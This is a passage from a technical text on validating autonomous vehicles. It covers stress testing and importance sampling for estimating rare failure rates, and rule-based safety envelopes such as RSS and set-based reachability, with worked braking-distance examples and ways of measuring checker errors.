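3. A collision ends the run without further penalty.
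4. If time runs out first, the penalty is 10,000 plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian.
5. Over many runs, reinforcement learning adjusts the adversary towards smaller total penalties.

The penalty for a run without a collision is so large that the adversary must first cause a collision. It can then improve its score only by causing one with more ordinary behaviour. Koren and colleagues also tried a tree search in place of the learned adversary. The tree search needed 2 to 1,600 times as many simulation steps as the learned adversary, by a count that allows for repeated runs.

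In two of the three versions of the scene, the pedestrian turned towards the car. Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian for these collisions and considered them no help to a designer. In the other version, the pedestrian started farther from the road and walked almost straight across. The car hit the pedestrian because its driving model did not respond to people until they were in the road. A designer can fix this by making the model take account of people beyond the kerb.

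AST often produces unhelpful results. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that it tends to find unavoidable collisions and to repeat the same types of failure. They found a wider range of failures by adding knowledge about driving to the search. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, but this requires a formal definition of responsibility.

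The "most likely" failure is also only the most likely under the probability model p. In the crosswalk study, the average simulated pedestrian keeps the same course whatever the car does. Real people stop, hurry or step back, so a better pedestrian model could change the ranking of failures.

### What plain simulation costs

The direct way to estimate P_fail is Monte Carlo simulation, in which the tester draws n sequences from p, runs them and takes the share that fail. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, give the variance of one run, relative to the square of the true probability, as (1 − P_fail)/P_fail. The relative standard error after n runs is therefore

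√[(1 − P_fail) / (n P_fail)].

For a P_fail of one in a million and a relative error of 10%, n is about 1/(10⁻⁶ × 0.1²), or 100 million runs. About 100 of these would fail.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) report 2,000 random runs of one truck scenario in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. The runs took about 26 hours, or 47 seconds each, and they priced computing at $1.20 an hour. At that speed, 100 million runs would take 150 years on one machine and cost about $1.6 million. A large company could finish in two months with a thousand machines, but that would cover only one scenario and one software release.

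### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing from a different distribution, q, under which failures are more common. The tester then corrects for the exaggeration by weighting each failure:

P̂_fail = (1/N) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · 1{xᵢ fails}.

The indicator 1{xᵢ fails} is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A failing sequence that is 1,000 times as likely under q as under p counts as one thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as every failure that is possible under p is also possible under q.

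The ideal q would produce only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities. Every weight would then equal P_fail and a single run would give the exact answer, but nobody can construct this q without already knowing P_fail. The cross-entropy method approximates it in stages:

1. Start with a q close to p, draw a batch of sequences and rank the runs by robustness.
2. Treat the most dangerous share of the batch, typically between 1% and 20%, as if they were failures.
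3. Adjust q so that it produces such sequences more often, using the weights p/q to keep their proportions right.
4. Draw a new batch from the adjusted q, and repeat until the selected runs are real failures.
5. Estimate P_fail with the weighted formula.

An invented example with a single random number shows how much the number of runs can fall. Let X be the pedestrian's timing relative to the average, in standard deviations, with a normal distribution. Suppose the car hits the pedestrian only if X is at least 4.75, which has a probability of about one in a million. If the tester draws X from a normal distribution centred on 4.75 instead of 0, half the runs end in a collision, and about 540 runs are enough to estimate the collision probability with a relative error of 10%.

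### How a missed failure type distorts the estimate

Suppose the car also fails when X is −4.53 or lower, which has a probability of about 3 in a million. The true P_fail is then 4 in a million. A sampler centred on 4.75 would produce an X that low about once in 10²⁰ runs, so the estimate after 540 runs is still about one in a million, a quarter of the true risk, and its calculated error is still about 10%.

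Because q gives every value of X some probability, the estimate would be correct if averaged over an impossibly large number of runs, which would include extremely rare failures with weights above 10¹⁴. Arief and colleagues prove more generally that if q misses an important region of failures, the estimate is too low, and the usual measure of its error will probably look acceptable. The survey recommends treating large weights as a sign of a poor q, but that check cannot help in this example because the runs with large weights never occur in practice.

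Arief and colleagues address this by estimating an upper bound instead. They train a classifier to enclose all the failures, even if it also encloses some safe sequences, and then use importance sampling on the enclosed set, with a separate centre for each region. The guarantee that no failure lies outside the set depends on a geometric condition, roughly that making every disturbance larger never turns a failure into a safe run. Traffic often violates this condition. For example, a pedestrian who walks at a moderate speed may be hit, while a faster one would already have cleared the lane.

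### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) is the best-known demonstration of importance sampling in driving. The researchers trained the surrounding traffic to test the car. Most of the time, every surrounding vehicle behaves like the human drivers in recorded data. At selected moments, the vehicle that poses the greatest danger may make an adversarial manoeuvre, such as cutting in. A neural network sets the probability of that manoeuvre.

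The weight of a run is the product of p/q over all its time steps. The ratio is 1 wherever the traffic behaves naturally, so changing the traffic's behaviour only occasionally keeps the weights from becoming extreme. This also makes training difficult, because almost all the data come from moments when nothing dangerous could happen. Feng and colleagues removed those moments and joined the remaining ones together, which is why they call the method "dense". In a preliminary experiment on causing crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on the same problem.

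They then counted the tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

| Test | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m on a two-lane highway, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| 25 km on a three-lane highway, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
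| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The real car was a Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving system, among virtual vehicles. The speed-ups for the track come from a calculated comparison, because no one ran 25 million tests on the track.

The evidence is stronger for the 400-metre case, because Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million simulations in natural traffic. The car crashed in 0.32% of runs in the trained traffic and 0.000016% of runs in natural traffic, so each crash in the trained traffic had to be weighted, on average, as about 1/20,000 of a crash. After weighting, the two methods gave matching results for the crash rate, the types of crash and their severity, within the precision of the estimates.

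In one variant in the same study, Feng and colleagues collected the training data with the policy they were training. The unweighted crash rate rose during training, which looked like success, but the final estimate of P_fail was too low. They noticed the error by comparing the estimate with the result from natural traffic. A tester who uses importance sampling because plain simulation would take too much computation won't have that result to check against.

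### Generative models and a commercial truck

Much of the early work tested simple driving models, which fail often. In Warner and colleagues' scenario, a car cuts in ahead of a truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of the car's position. Three of the nine researchers on Warner's team work at Torc Robotics. The Intelligent Driver Model, a textbook formula that Koren and colleagues had adapted for their crosswalk scenario, crashed in 40% of random runs, while a commercial truck planner did not crash in 2,000 runs. That planner chooses paths by a hierarchy of rules and is not learned, but the search still treats it as a black box.

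They tried AST and a newer method based on a diffusion model, a generative model that turns random noise into new examples resembling its training data. The diffusion method starts with 500 random sequences of position errors, keeps the 30% that bring the truck closest to the other vehicle, trains the model on those, and draws new sequences from it. It then repeats the selection and training.

In 300 final runs each, AST caused a collision in about 95% and the diffusion method in 3%. The diffusion method's failures were far more probable under the assumed errors and more varied, whereas AST had settled on a single pattern. AST therefore did worse at finding likely failures, the task it was designed for. Of the diffusion method's nine collisions, four were physically unavoidable and five were failures of the planner.

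A developer also has to work out how many separate problems lie behind hundreds of collisions. Warner and colleagues sorted the AST collisions into three groups using principal component analysis, which finds a few patterns that explain most of the variation in a dataset. Errors in the distance ahead mattered more than errors to the side. When they replayed the typical error sequence of each group, it caused collisions again.

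The 95% and 3% figures measure how often the search succeeds, and Warner and colleagues did not use weights to convert them into estimates of P_fail. The only direct evidence about P_fail is the 2,000 random runs without a collision. By the failure-free rule used for road tests, these runs put P_fail below 0.15% at 95% confidence, so the truck might fail once in a thousand such situations or once in a billion.

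Other recent work on generative models has not closed this gap for a commercial system. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) samples failures at a simulated intersection with only two vehicles, both using the Intelligent Driver Model to control their speed. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) argues that steering a diffusion model with predicted robustness scores is a form of importance sampling, provided that the scores rank scenarios correctly. That condition is least likely to hold for a failure type nobody has seen, because the predictor may rank it as safe. *TeraSim* (2025) generates whole traffic scenes and raises the frequency of dangerous events, including chains of unlikely ones. It claims to uncover unknown failures specific to each vehicle, which seems plausible for failures that arise from the movements of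 other road users.

### What the simulator has to get right

The failures a falsifier finds in simulation must also be possible on real roads. Estimating P_fail also requires a simulator that produces every important failure at the right frequency.

Sensors are the hardest part to simulate when testing a learned perception system. Warner and colleagues added an error to the other vehicle's position instead of simulating camera or lidar data. The error had a standard deviation of 2 metres lengthwise at a distance of 50 metres. They had not measured it but treated it as the worst that a sensor specification would allow, so a real truck meeting the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This argument is reasonable for position errors, but it does not cover a vehicle that perception misses altogether, because the simulated truck always detected the other vehicle. Feng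 and colleagues' track tests have a similar gap, because a virtual vehicle does not reflect the laser pulses of a real lidar. Adding realistic images does not fully solve the problem either. Ghalan and colleagues, for example, had to abandon the fog formula.

Traffic in the simulator must also react to the car being tested. If a tester replays a recording and the car brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the recorded vehicle behind will drive into it, although a human driver would have slowed down. Replay can also hide failures, such as when two cars would each have waited for the other. Reactive models avoid these errors but introduce assumptions about how people behave, such as that a pedestrian always holds course.

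The estimate depends directly on the frequencies in p, just as the result of a road test depends on the share of foggy hours, and the frequencies of the rarest events are the least well known. Under a normal distribution, an error of more than five standard deviations in one direction occurs about once in 3.5 million measurements. Under a distribution with the same standard deviation but heavier tails (Student's t with five degrees of freedom), it occurs about once in 1,500. A few thousand measurements might not be enough to distinguish the two reliably. Warner and colleagues also note that real sensor errors are complex and skewed.

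Feng and colleagues found close agreement between two simulations, which shows that the acceleration works but not that either simulation matches the road. A tester can check the match by restaging simulated runs on a track with physical targets. Restaging failures shows how many are real, and this is easy because a search finds plenty of them. The number of simulated passes that fail on the track matters more for safety but is much harder to measure. Even if 300 randomly chosen passes all pass again on the track, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 1% of simulated passes would fail there. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, recommend using data from vehicles in service to improve both the virtual models and the choice of test cases.

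### Scenario coverage

A tester who cannot rely on p can instead measure coverage, which is how thoroughly the tests fill the space of possible scenarios. One measure in the survey is dispersion, the radius of the largest ball in that space that contains no test. Another, star discrepancy, compares the share of tests in each region with that region's share of the volume. If a region makes up 10% of the space but contains only 2% of the tests, the tester should add runs there. Testing can stop when further runs barely raise the coverage.

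Testers can achieve high coverage of the cruise control's four parameters, but not of sequences of 200 numbers. Coverage also includes only the parameters that the tester thought of. A widely used scheme divides a driving scenario into six layers: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. Feng and colleagues varied mainly the moving objects and the road geometry. Waymo's recalled cars drove into closed construction sites, which belong to the temporary changes layer, so even perfect coverage of moving objects and road geometry could have missed this hazard.

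No list of parameters can be complete in an open world. Marko and colleagues conclude that some scenarios, such as a cyclist on a highway, may never be tested and that the vehicle has to cope with them anyway.

### After a search that finds nothing

If the tester drew the runs at random from p, the failure-free rule applies with runs in place of hours, so supporting a limit of one in a million on the failure probability per run requires 3.0 million runs without a failure. The survey gives a more general bound, Hoeffding's inequality, but it is so loose for rare events that the same claim would require 1.8 trillion runs.

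A falsifier or an AST adversary does not draw from p, so a tester cannot infer anything about P_fail from the number of its runs. The tester can claim only that a particular search, with a stated budget and range of disturbances, found no failure of a particular release in a particular simulator. A poor search can miss failures that exist. When Warner and colleagues varied the learning rate used to train AST, the share of runs with a collision fell from 96% to 3% with the same truck and scenario. With a slightly safer truck, the badly tuned search might have found no collisions. A tester can make the claim more credible by running the same search on an older release with known defects and reporting how many it finds.

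If no run fails, importance sampling estimates the failure probability as zero. This is not evidence of safety, because the runs drawn from q may have missed the failures. A cautious tester can draw some of the runs from p instead. If 3.0 million runs from p produce no failure, they support the limit of one in a million regardless of what the runs from q missed.

Even that limit applies only to the simulator. If the sensors and traffic are realistic, but a sequence could actually occur up to ten times as often as p assumes, the limit for the road is ten in a million.

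## Building a rule-based envelope around a learned planner

Road tests and simulations sample the situations a car may meet. A safety envelope checks every trajectory the learned planner proposes, in the car's current situation. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff present this as an advantage over testing. To gain this advantage, designers have to define what counts as safe and prove that the car can always stay within that definition.

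### The Simplex architecture

Most envelopes follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a switch between a high-performance control subsystem and a high-assurance one. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove it for a fast one. They run the fast program in isolation, let it rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, and check whether its output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the system uses the slow program, so the final list is always correct, however the fast program works.

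A driving command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha proposes checking only whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. He cites the example of the Boeing 777, whose complex normal flight controller should keep the aircraft within the states that a simpler secondary controller, derived from the Boeing 747's, can stabilise.

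In an ADS, the learned planner (the doer) proposes trajectories, and a separate checker accepts or rejects each one. If the checker rejects a trajectory, a fallback takes over, typically a simple braking manoeuvre. The checker can err by accepting a dangerous trajectory (a missed intervention) or rejecting a safe one (a false intervention).

The safety proof does not depend on how the planner works. The checker accepts a trajectory only if the fallback will still be able to bring the car to safety at the next check. Otherwise the fallback takes over immediately, while it can still do so. If the fallback can bring the car to safety at the start of the trip, the car never reaches a state from which the fallback would fail. This argument uses the proposed trajectory but not the network's weights or training data, so it would be equally valid for a planner that chose its trajectories at random.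 Pek and Althoff tried something close to this by feeding random steering and acceleration inputs to their system in a BMW 7 Series. A good planner still matters, because a bad one would keep triggering the fallback.

The argument depends on the rest of the software. Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the complex component do not corrupt the simple one, that the simple one runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault they have agreed to consider. A planner that shares memory with the checker, or that can use up the checker's computing time, could invalidate the proof even if it never proposed a dangerous trajectory.

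### Five design steps

Building an envelope on this pattern takes five steps:

1. State the condition to preserve. "No collision so far" is too weak, because a car two metres behind another at highway speed satisfies it and may have no way to avoid a crash. The condition has to guarantee that the fallback will still work.
2. State what other road users may do. If they may do anything at all, the only safe car is a parked one.
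3. Design a simple fallback manoeuvre, such as braking in the lane at a fixed rate. Pek and Althoff rule out machine learning for this step, because the fallback has to meet strict deadlines and be open to audit.
4. Prove that the fallback stays available, so that the car always has a safe manoeuvre ready.
5. Set the point of intervention. The checker can wait until the last moment at which the fallback still works, or it can act earlier and more gently.

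### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known set of rules for such an envelope is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and automated driving systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a car surrounded by others on a multi-lane highway can do nothing to guarantee that none of them will hit it. The goal of RSS is therefore a car that never causes a collision and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others.

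RSS defines "causes" by formalising the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It turns this principle into five rules. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must be careful where visibility is limited, and it must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

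The simplest case is a single lane in which one car follows another. The condition to preserve is a minimum gap:

d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + ½ a_max ρ² + (v_r + a_max ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)}

- d_min is the smallest safe distance between the front of the rear car and the back of the car ahead.
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the car ahead.
- ρ is the response time, the delay before the rear car starts to brake.
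- a_max is the most that the rear car may accelerate during that delay.
- b_min is the least deceleration that the rear car will then apply.
- b_max is the hardest braking assumed for the car ahead.

Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s (45 mph). The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which it may accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s². The car ahead brakes at up to 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 m/s. It then needs 21.5²/8 = 57.8 metres to stop. The car ahead stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The minimum gap is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

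The fallback in RSS is the "proper response". When the gap becomes too short, the car may do anything during the response time except accelerate faster than a_max. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again, and if it stops, it must not start moving while the gap is too short. The formula already assumes that the planner accelerates at a_max throughout the response time, so the proof requires only that the planner stay within that limit, which a few lines of conventional code can enforce.

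Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which follows this response never hits the car ahead. The gap is safe at the start, so it must become unsafe before any collision. From the moment it does, the proper response either restores a safe gap or stops the car without a collision, by the definition of d_min. The same reasoning then applies from the car's new state. The proof assumes that the car ahead never reverses and never brakes harder than b_max.

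Cars driving towards each other need a different formula because both have to brake. RSS adds the distances each car covers while responding and braking, and assumes that the car on the wrong side of the road brakes harder. For two cars approaching each other at 10 m/s each, with the same response time and acceleration as before, the minimum gap is 49 metres if the car in its own lane brakes at 3 m/s² and the other at 4 m/s².

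RSS also stays simple in heavy traffic, because the car calculates its response to every other vehicle separately. Each calculation gives a maximum acceleration, and the car stays within the lowest. This works only because the rules never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, it could require acceleration and braking at once, and the proof would no longer apply.

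### Caution and traffic flow

The parameters determine how cautiously the car drives. If it can rely on braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap in the example falls from 43 to 24 metres. The table shows the effect on traffic at 20 m/s if every car were five metres long and kept exactly the minimum gap:

| Own braking (b_min) | Braking ahead (b_max) | Minimum gap | Gap in seconds | Cars per lane per hour |
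|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 24 m | 1.2 | 2,500 |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43 m | 2.2 | 1,500 |
| 6 m/s² | no limit | 49 m | 2.4 | 1,300 |
| 4 m/s² | no limit | 68 m | 3.4 | 1,000 |

If the rules assume no limit on how hard the vehicle ahead can brake, the car must treat every vehicle in front as if it were already standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this approach because it would prevent a normal flow of traffic. Long gaps can also fail in practice because other drivers move into them, and the car then has to brake to restore the distance.

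A limit that is too low can lead to a collision. If the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² when the rule assumed 8, a car following at exactly 43 metres is 5 metres too close. In the formula's worst case, it hits the car ahead at about 6 m/s (14 mph). Mathematics cannot determine how much of this risk to accept, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the values. Mobileye has a commercial interest in an agreed rule, since a car that follows it can be blamed for less, but a public decision on these values still seems better than a private one.

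IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, covers part of this. For common traffic situations, it lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model must include, such as how hard a car ahead may brake or how fast a pedestrian may move, but it does not prescribe the values. Suppose two developers both follow the standard and both assume their own car brakes at 6 m/s². One could assume the car ahead also brakes at 6 m/s² and keep a gap of 16 metres, while the other could assume it brakes at 8 m/s² and keep a gap of 24 metres at the same speed.

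### Checking against every legal movement

RSS needs a rule for each kind of encounter, while set-based reachability uses one general calculation. For each future moment, the software computes the region that each road user could occupy, and the car must stay out of all these regions.

The regions grow quickly. A car at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s² will be between 16 and 21.5 metres further on after one second, and between 24 and 46 metres after two. If a planner's whole trajectory had to avoid such regions for several seconds, the checker would reject many sensible plans. Pek and Althoff solve this by verifying only a short part of the plan together with a fallback:

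1. The planner proposes a trajectory, based on what the other road users will most likely do.
2. The checker computes every movement they could make within the traffic rules.
3. It finds the time-to-react, the last moment along the proposed trajectory at which a collision-free escape is guaranteed to exist.
4. It computes a fail-safe trajectory from that moment to a state in which the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place. It tries braking first and then swerving into the next lane.
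5. If both parts pass, the car may follow the proposed trajectory up to the time-to-react. If not, the car continues with the trajectory it verified last time, including its fail-safe part.

The proof is again by induction. The car starts from a standstill, which is safe. In each planning cycle it either receives a new verified trajectory or keeps the old one, so it always has a verified trajectory to follow. Once the danger is over, the planner can regain control by proposing a trajectory that passes the check.

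For braking behind another car, Pek and Althoff use almost the same distance formula as RSS, but assume that the following car does not accelerate during the response time. In the example where that car brakes at 4 m/s², this reduces the required distance from 43 metres to 35. Swerving can require a much shorter gap. Moving 3.5 metres sideways with an acceleration of 4 m/s² takes 1.5 seconds, including a steering delay of 0.2 seconds. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the gap shrinks by about 9 metres in that time, so a gap of about 9 metres is enough, provided that no predicted region overlaps the next lane.

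Pek and Althoff's method intervenes as late as possible, because they believe designers usually want this from a safety system. A late intervention interferes less with the planner but may be harsh. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes the drawback of a gentle fallback, which takes longer. The checker then has to predict further ahead, so the predicted regions grow and the car drives more cautiously. The paper's evaluation used a deceleration of 4 m/s² as a compromise.

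Pek, Manzinger and colleagues tested the approach on urban scenarios recorded in real traffic (*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, 2020). The car executed only safe trajectories, even with a planner that was unaware of other road users. This is good evidence that the planner's internals do not matter. Althoff said in TUM's press release *Security software for autonomous vehicles* that the safety module did not reduce driving performance. These are the developers' own results, and recorded road users cannot react to the car. How often such guards intervene and what they miss are separate measurement questions.

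Other researchers have put the same kind of check around different planners. *SanDRA* (2025) uses it with a large language model that makes driving decisions, and computes fail-safe solutions in parallel. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), every component that proposes a manoeuvre must supply both a planned trajectory and a fail-safe one. The safety check applies to the fail-safe trajectory, which must avoid every place that other road users could reach under worst-case assumptions.

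Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other people follow common-sense rules, which they may not do. The criticism is fair, but their own guarantee also assumes that others obey traffic law. The two approaches are therefore more alike than the criticism suggests, although Pek and Althoff's method can adjust its predictions when it detects an individual breaking a rule.

### People the car cannot see

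The same worst-case reasoning can set the speed cap that protects a pedestrian hidden behind the parked van. To apply it, the car only has to recognise that the van hides an area. Suppose the pedestrian needs τ seconds to walk from the edge of the van into the car's path. When the pedestrian appears, the car must be far enough away to stop, or close enough to pass before the pedestrian arrives. Stopping takes vρ + v²/(2b) metres at speed v and braking b, and passing is possible from up to vτ metres. No dangerous distance remains between the two if

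v ≤ 2b (τ − ρ).

If the car responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², and a pedestrian walks at 1.5 m/s across a side clearance of 1.5 metres, τ is 1 second and the car may drive at up to 6 m/s (13 mph). With a clearance of 1 metre, the limit falls to 2 m/s, about walking pace. If the pedestrian may run at 3 m/s across a clearance of 1.5 metres, no speed is safe. The developer then has to make an assumption about how people behave near parked vehicles, have the car pass further from those vehicles, or reduce the response time.

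### Correcting a command instead of rejecting it

A Simplex checker rejects a proposal outright, which can produce sudden changes between two styles of driving. A gentler alternative changes the planner's command by the smallest amount that makes it safe. The usual tool is a control barrier function, a number h that measures the remaining safety margin and must not fall below zero. If the planner asks for acceleration u_plan, the software solves a small optimisation problem in every cycle:

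minimise (u − u_plan)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh.

The constraint lets the margin shrink no faster than γ times the remaining margin. When the car is far from danger, the planner's command passes unchanged.

Suppose a rule requires the gap d to the car in front to be at least the distance travelled in two seconds at the current speed v, so the margin is h = d − 2v. If the front car's speed is v_f and the following car's acceleration is u, the margin changes at the rate v_f − v − 2u. Keeping the margin from shrinking faster than γh limits the acceleration to (v_f − v + γh)/2. For a car driving at 20 m/s, 44 metres behind a car at 18 m/s, with γ at 0.5 per second, the limit is zero. The software therefore changes a request to accelerate at 1.5 m/s² into a request to hold speed, but passes on a request to brake at 1 m/s² unchanged. At a gap of 40 metres, it would require braking of at least 1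 m/s².

However, this rule does not account for how hard the car can brake. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 40 metres apart, and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², then after 1.4 seconds the constraint requires braking at more than 4 m/s². A car limited to 4 m/s² cannot comply, so the guarantee fails. A valid margin must include the braking limits of both cars, as the RSS formula does. Correcting a command therefore requires the same proof as rejecting one, namely that a permitted command will always exist.

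RSS can also work in this way, since its rules produce a maximum acceleration that the software can impose on any planner. Correction suits gradual adjustments, such as changes to the following distance, but is probably less suitable for choices between distinct manoeuvres. If a planner begins to merge between two cars and the gap closes, a small change to the merge may not help, and the car needs a complete alternative, such as a fail-safe trajectory.

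### What formal proofs of the architecture add

Proofs on paper can contain errors and unstated assumptions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion, to check the part of RSS that concerns distances along the lane. The researchers also compiled their model into Python code. When a simulation of an unverified model produced a collision, they could trace the counterexample back to the mathematics.

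That proof concerns the rule itself. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, proved properties of the whole arrangement of planner, checker and fallback. They write each claim in the form

A : [P] α [Q] : G.

If the program α starts when P is true, and the assumption A holds throughout, then the guarantee G also holds throughout and Q is true at the end. The general theorem applies even if the planner has no useful guarantee, provided that the fallback's starting condition still holds when the checker interrupts the planner. A safe fallback does not protect the vehicle if it starts too late, and a proof about the fallback alone would not reveal this.

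Their analysis also showed that handing control back to the planner could leave the car switching between planner and fallback forever, never completing its manoeuvre. They propose limiting the number of switches or using a timer to keep each fallback running for a minimum period. In their case study, the planner also regains control only when the car has a larger safety margin than it had when the planner lost control.

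Ordinary RSS prevents collisions but may leave the car stuck. For example, a car that has to stop on the hard shoulder could stay in the wrong lane indefinitely if it considered only the gap ahead. Goal-aware RSS, another extension, makes the fallback reach a goal as well as avoid collisions. It divides the task into steps, such as matching speed with a gap, changing lanes twice and stopping, and works backwards from the last step. To stop at the target from speed v with a deceleration of b_min, the car must begin the last step at least v²/(2b_min) metres away, so the preceding lane change must end at least that far from the target. The conditions on each earlier step are derived in the same way.

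The goal-aware proof assumes that the surrounding cars keep a constant speed, which real drivers often do not. Eberhart and colleagues therefore put ordinary RSS around the goal-aware fallback as a second layer, and proved two guarantees:

- If the other cars hold their speed, the car reaches the stopping place without a collision.
- If they change speed, the car may miss the stopping place but still does not collide, provided that cars behind it keep their distance.

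They simulated this with a research planner from Mazda that chooses among many candidate paths. In one run, a car in the next lane braked for half a second while the automated car was accelerating to merge. Ordinary RSS took over and braked. After the other car finished braking, the goal-aware layer resumed the original merge and reached the shoulder. In another run, the other car braked for two seconds, and the automated car merged behind a different vehicle instead. There were no collisions in any run. Such simulations can reveal programming errors, but they are weak evidence about whether real drivers behave as assumed.

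Formal models can also show exactly when to switch to the fallback. Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, modelled a checker that runs in cycles, as real software does. They found the switching condition by attempting the proof. The planner keeps control for one more cycle during the switch, so the checker must test whether the fallback would still work after two cycles of full acceleration.

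A car at 10 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 12.5 metres to stop. If it could first accelerate at 3 m/s² for two cycles of 0.1 seconds, the checker has to intervene at 16.1 metres. With cycles of 0.5 seconds, it has to intervene at 32.6 metres. A slower computer therefore makes the car more cautious, even with the same brakes and rules.

### The exact guarantee

Put together, these proofs support a conditional claim. Suppose that the car starts in a state from which its fallback is safe. It will then cause no collision of the kinds that the rules cover, whatever the learned planner proposes, as long as four conditions hold throughout the trip:

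- Perception reports every relevant road user, with errors in position and speed no larger than the rules allow for.
- The tyres and brakes deliver at least the assumed deceleration on the road as it is.
- The checker and fallback act within the assumed response time, and no fault in the planner can block or corrupt them.
- Other road users stay within the behaviour that the rules assume.

Perception is the weakest of these, because the envelope usually depends on learned components for it. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects obstacles as soon as they enter its field of view. Designers can allow for limited errors by enlarging each obstacle or lengthening the gap. In the example with both cars at 20 m/s, overestimating the speed of the car ahead by 2 m/s makes the calculated gap about 5 metres too short. These margins don't help if the car misses a pedestrian altogether. Shalev-Shwartz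 and colleagues treat sensing as a separate problem and propose using at least two independent subsystems that can each detect any object.

Friction matters most when it differs between vehicles. Suppose a car keeps a 24-metre gap based on braking at 6 m/s², but a wet road allows only 4 m/s². If the wet road also limits the car ahead to 4 m/s², a gap of 18 metres is enough to avoid a collision. If the car ahead has better tyres and still brakes at 8 m/s², the gap is 19 metres too short, and the rear car may hit the one ahead at 12 m/s (28 mph). An envelope therefore needs a cautious estimate of the available grip, or a fixed value low enough for the worst road in the ODD.

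A delay has a similar effect. If the response takes 1 second instead of 0.5, the minimum gap for a car that brakes at 4 m/s² rises from 43 to 63 metres. The guarantee would no longer hold for a car that kept 43 metres, even though its planner, rules and sensors were all working correctly.

The condition on other road users fails whenever someone does what the rules exclude. A car that hits a stationary truck stops far more sharply than brakes could stop it, and the vehicle behind may then need most of the 68 metres that RSS requires when there is no limit on how hard the car ahead can brake. The guarantee also does not cover collisions in which a driver hits the automated car from behind while its fallback is braking, because that driver is responsible under the rules. An envelope that brakes too often can therefore increase collisions even if it satisfies every proof.

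## Testing the envelope: what it stops and what it lets through

The proof behind an envelope depends on assumptions about perception, brakes, timing and other road users. Tests show how often the checker makes errors when those assumptions fail or when its programmers have made a mistake. The tests should measure both missed and false interventions.

### Injecting proposals and counting the errors

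Ordinary driving is a slow way to test a checker, because a good planner rarely proposes anything dangerous. Testers therefore inject proposals:

1. Collect a large set of traffic situations with the planner's proposed trajectory for each.
2. Turn some of the proposals into dangerous ones, for example by delaying the braking by a second or moving the path half a metre towards the parked cars.
3. Simulate every proposal without the checker. Label it dangerous if it leads to a collision or another harm that the tester has defined in advance, and safe otherwise.
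4. Give each proposal to the checker and record its verdict and the time it took.
5. After each rejection, simulate the fallback to the end, because a rejection that comes too late does not prevent the harm.

If the checker misses M of D dangerous proposals and wrongly rejects F of S safe ones, the missed intervention rate is m = M/D and the false intervention rate is f = F/S. Testers have to label each proposal dangerous or safe based on its simulated outcome. If they instead label a proposal dangerous only when it breaks one of the checker's rules, they will count any hazard the rules don't cover as safe.

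The failure-free rule from road testing also applies to the missed intervention rate, m. If a checker stops all of 300 dangerous proposals, m is below 1% at 95% confidence. Showing that m is below 0.01% at the same confidence requires the checker to stop all of 30,000. Both limits apply only to the mix of dangers that the tester injected.

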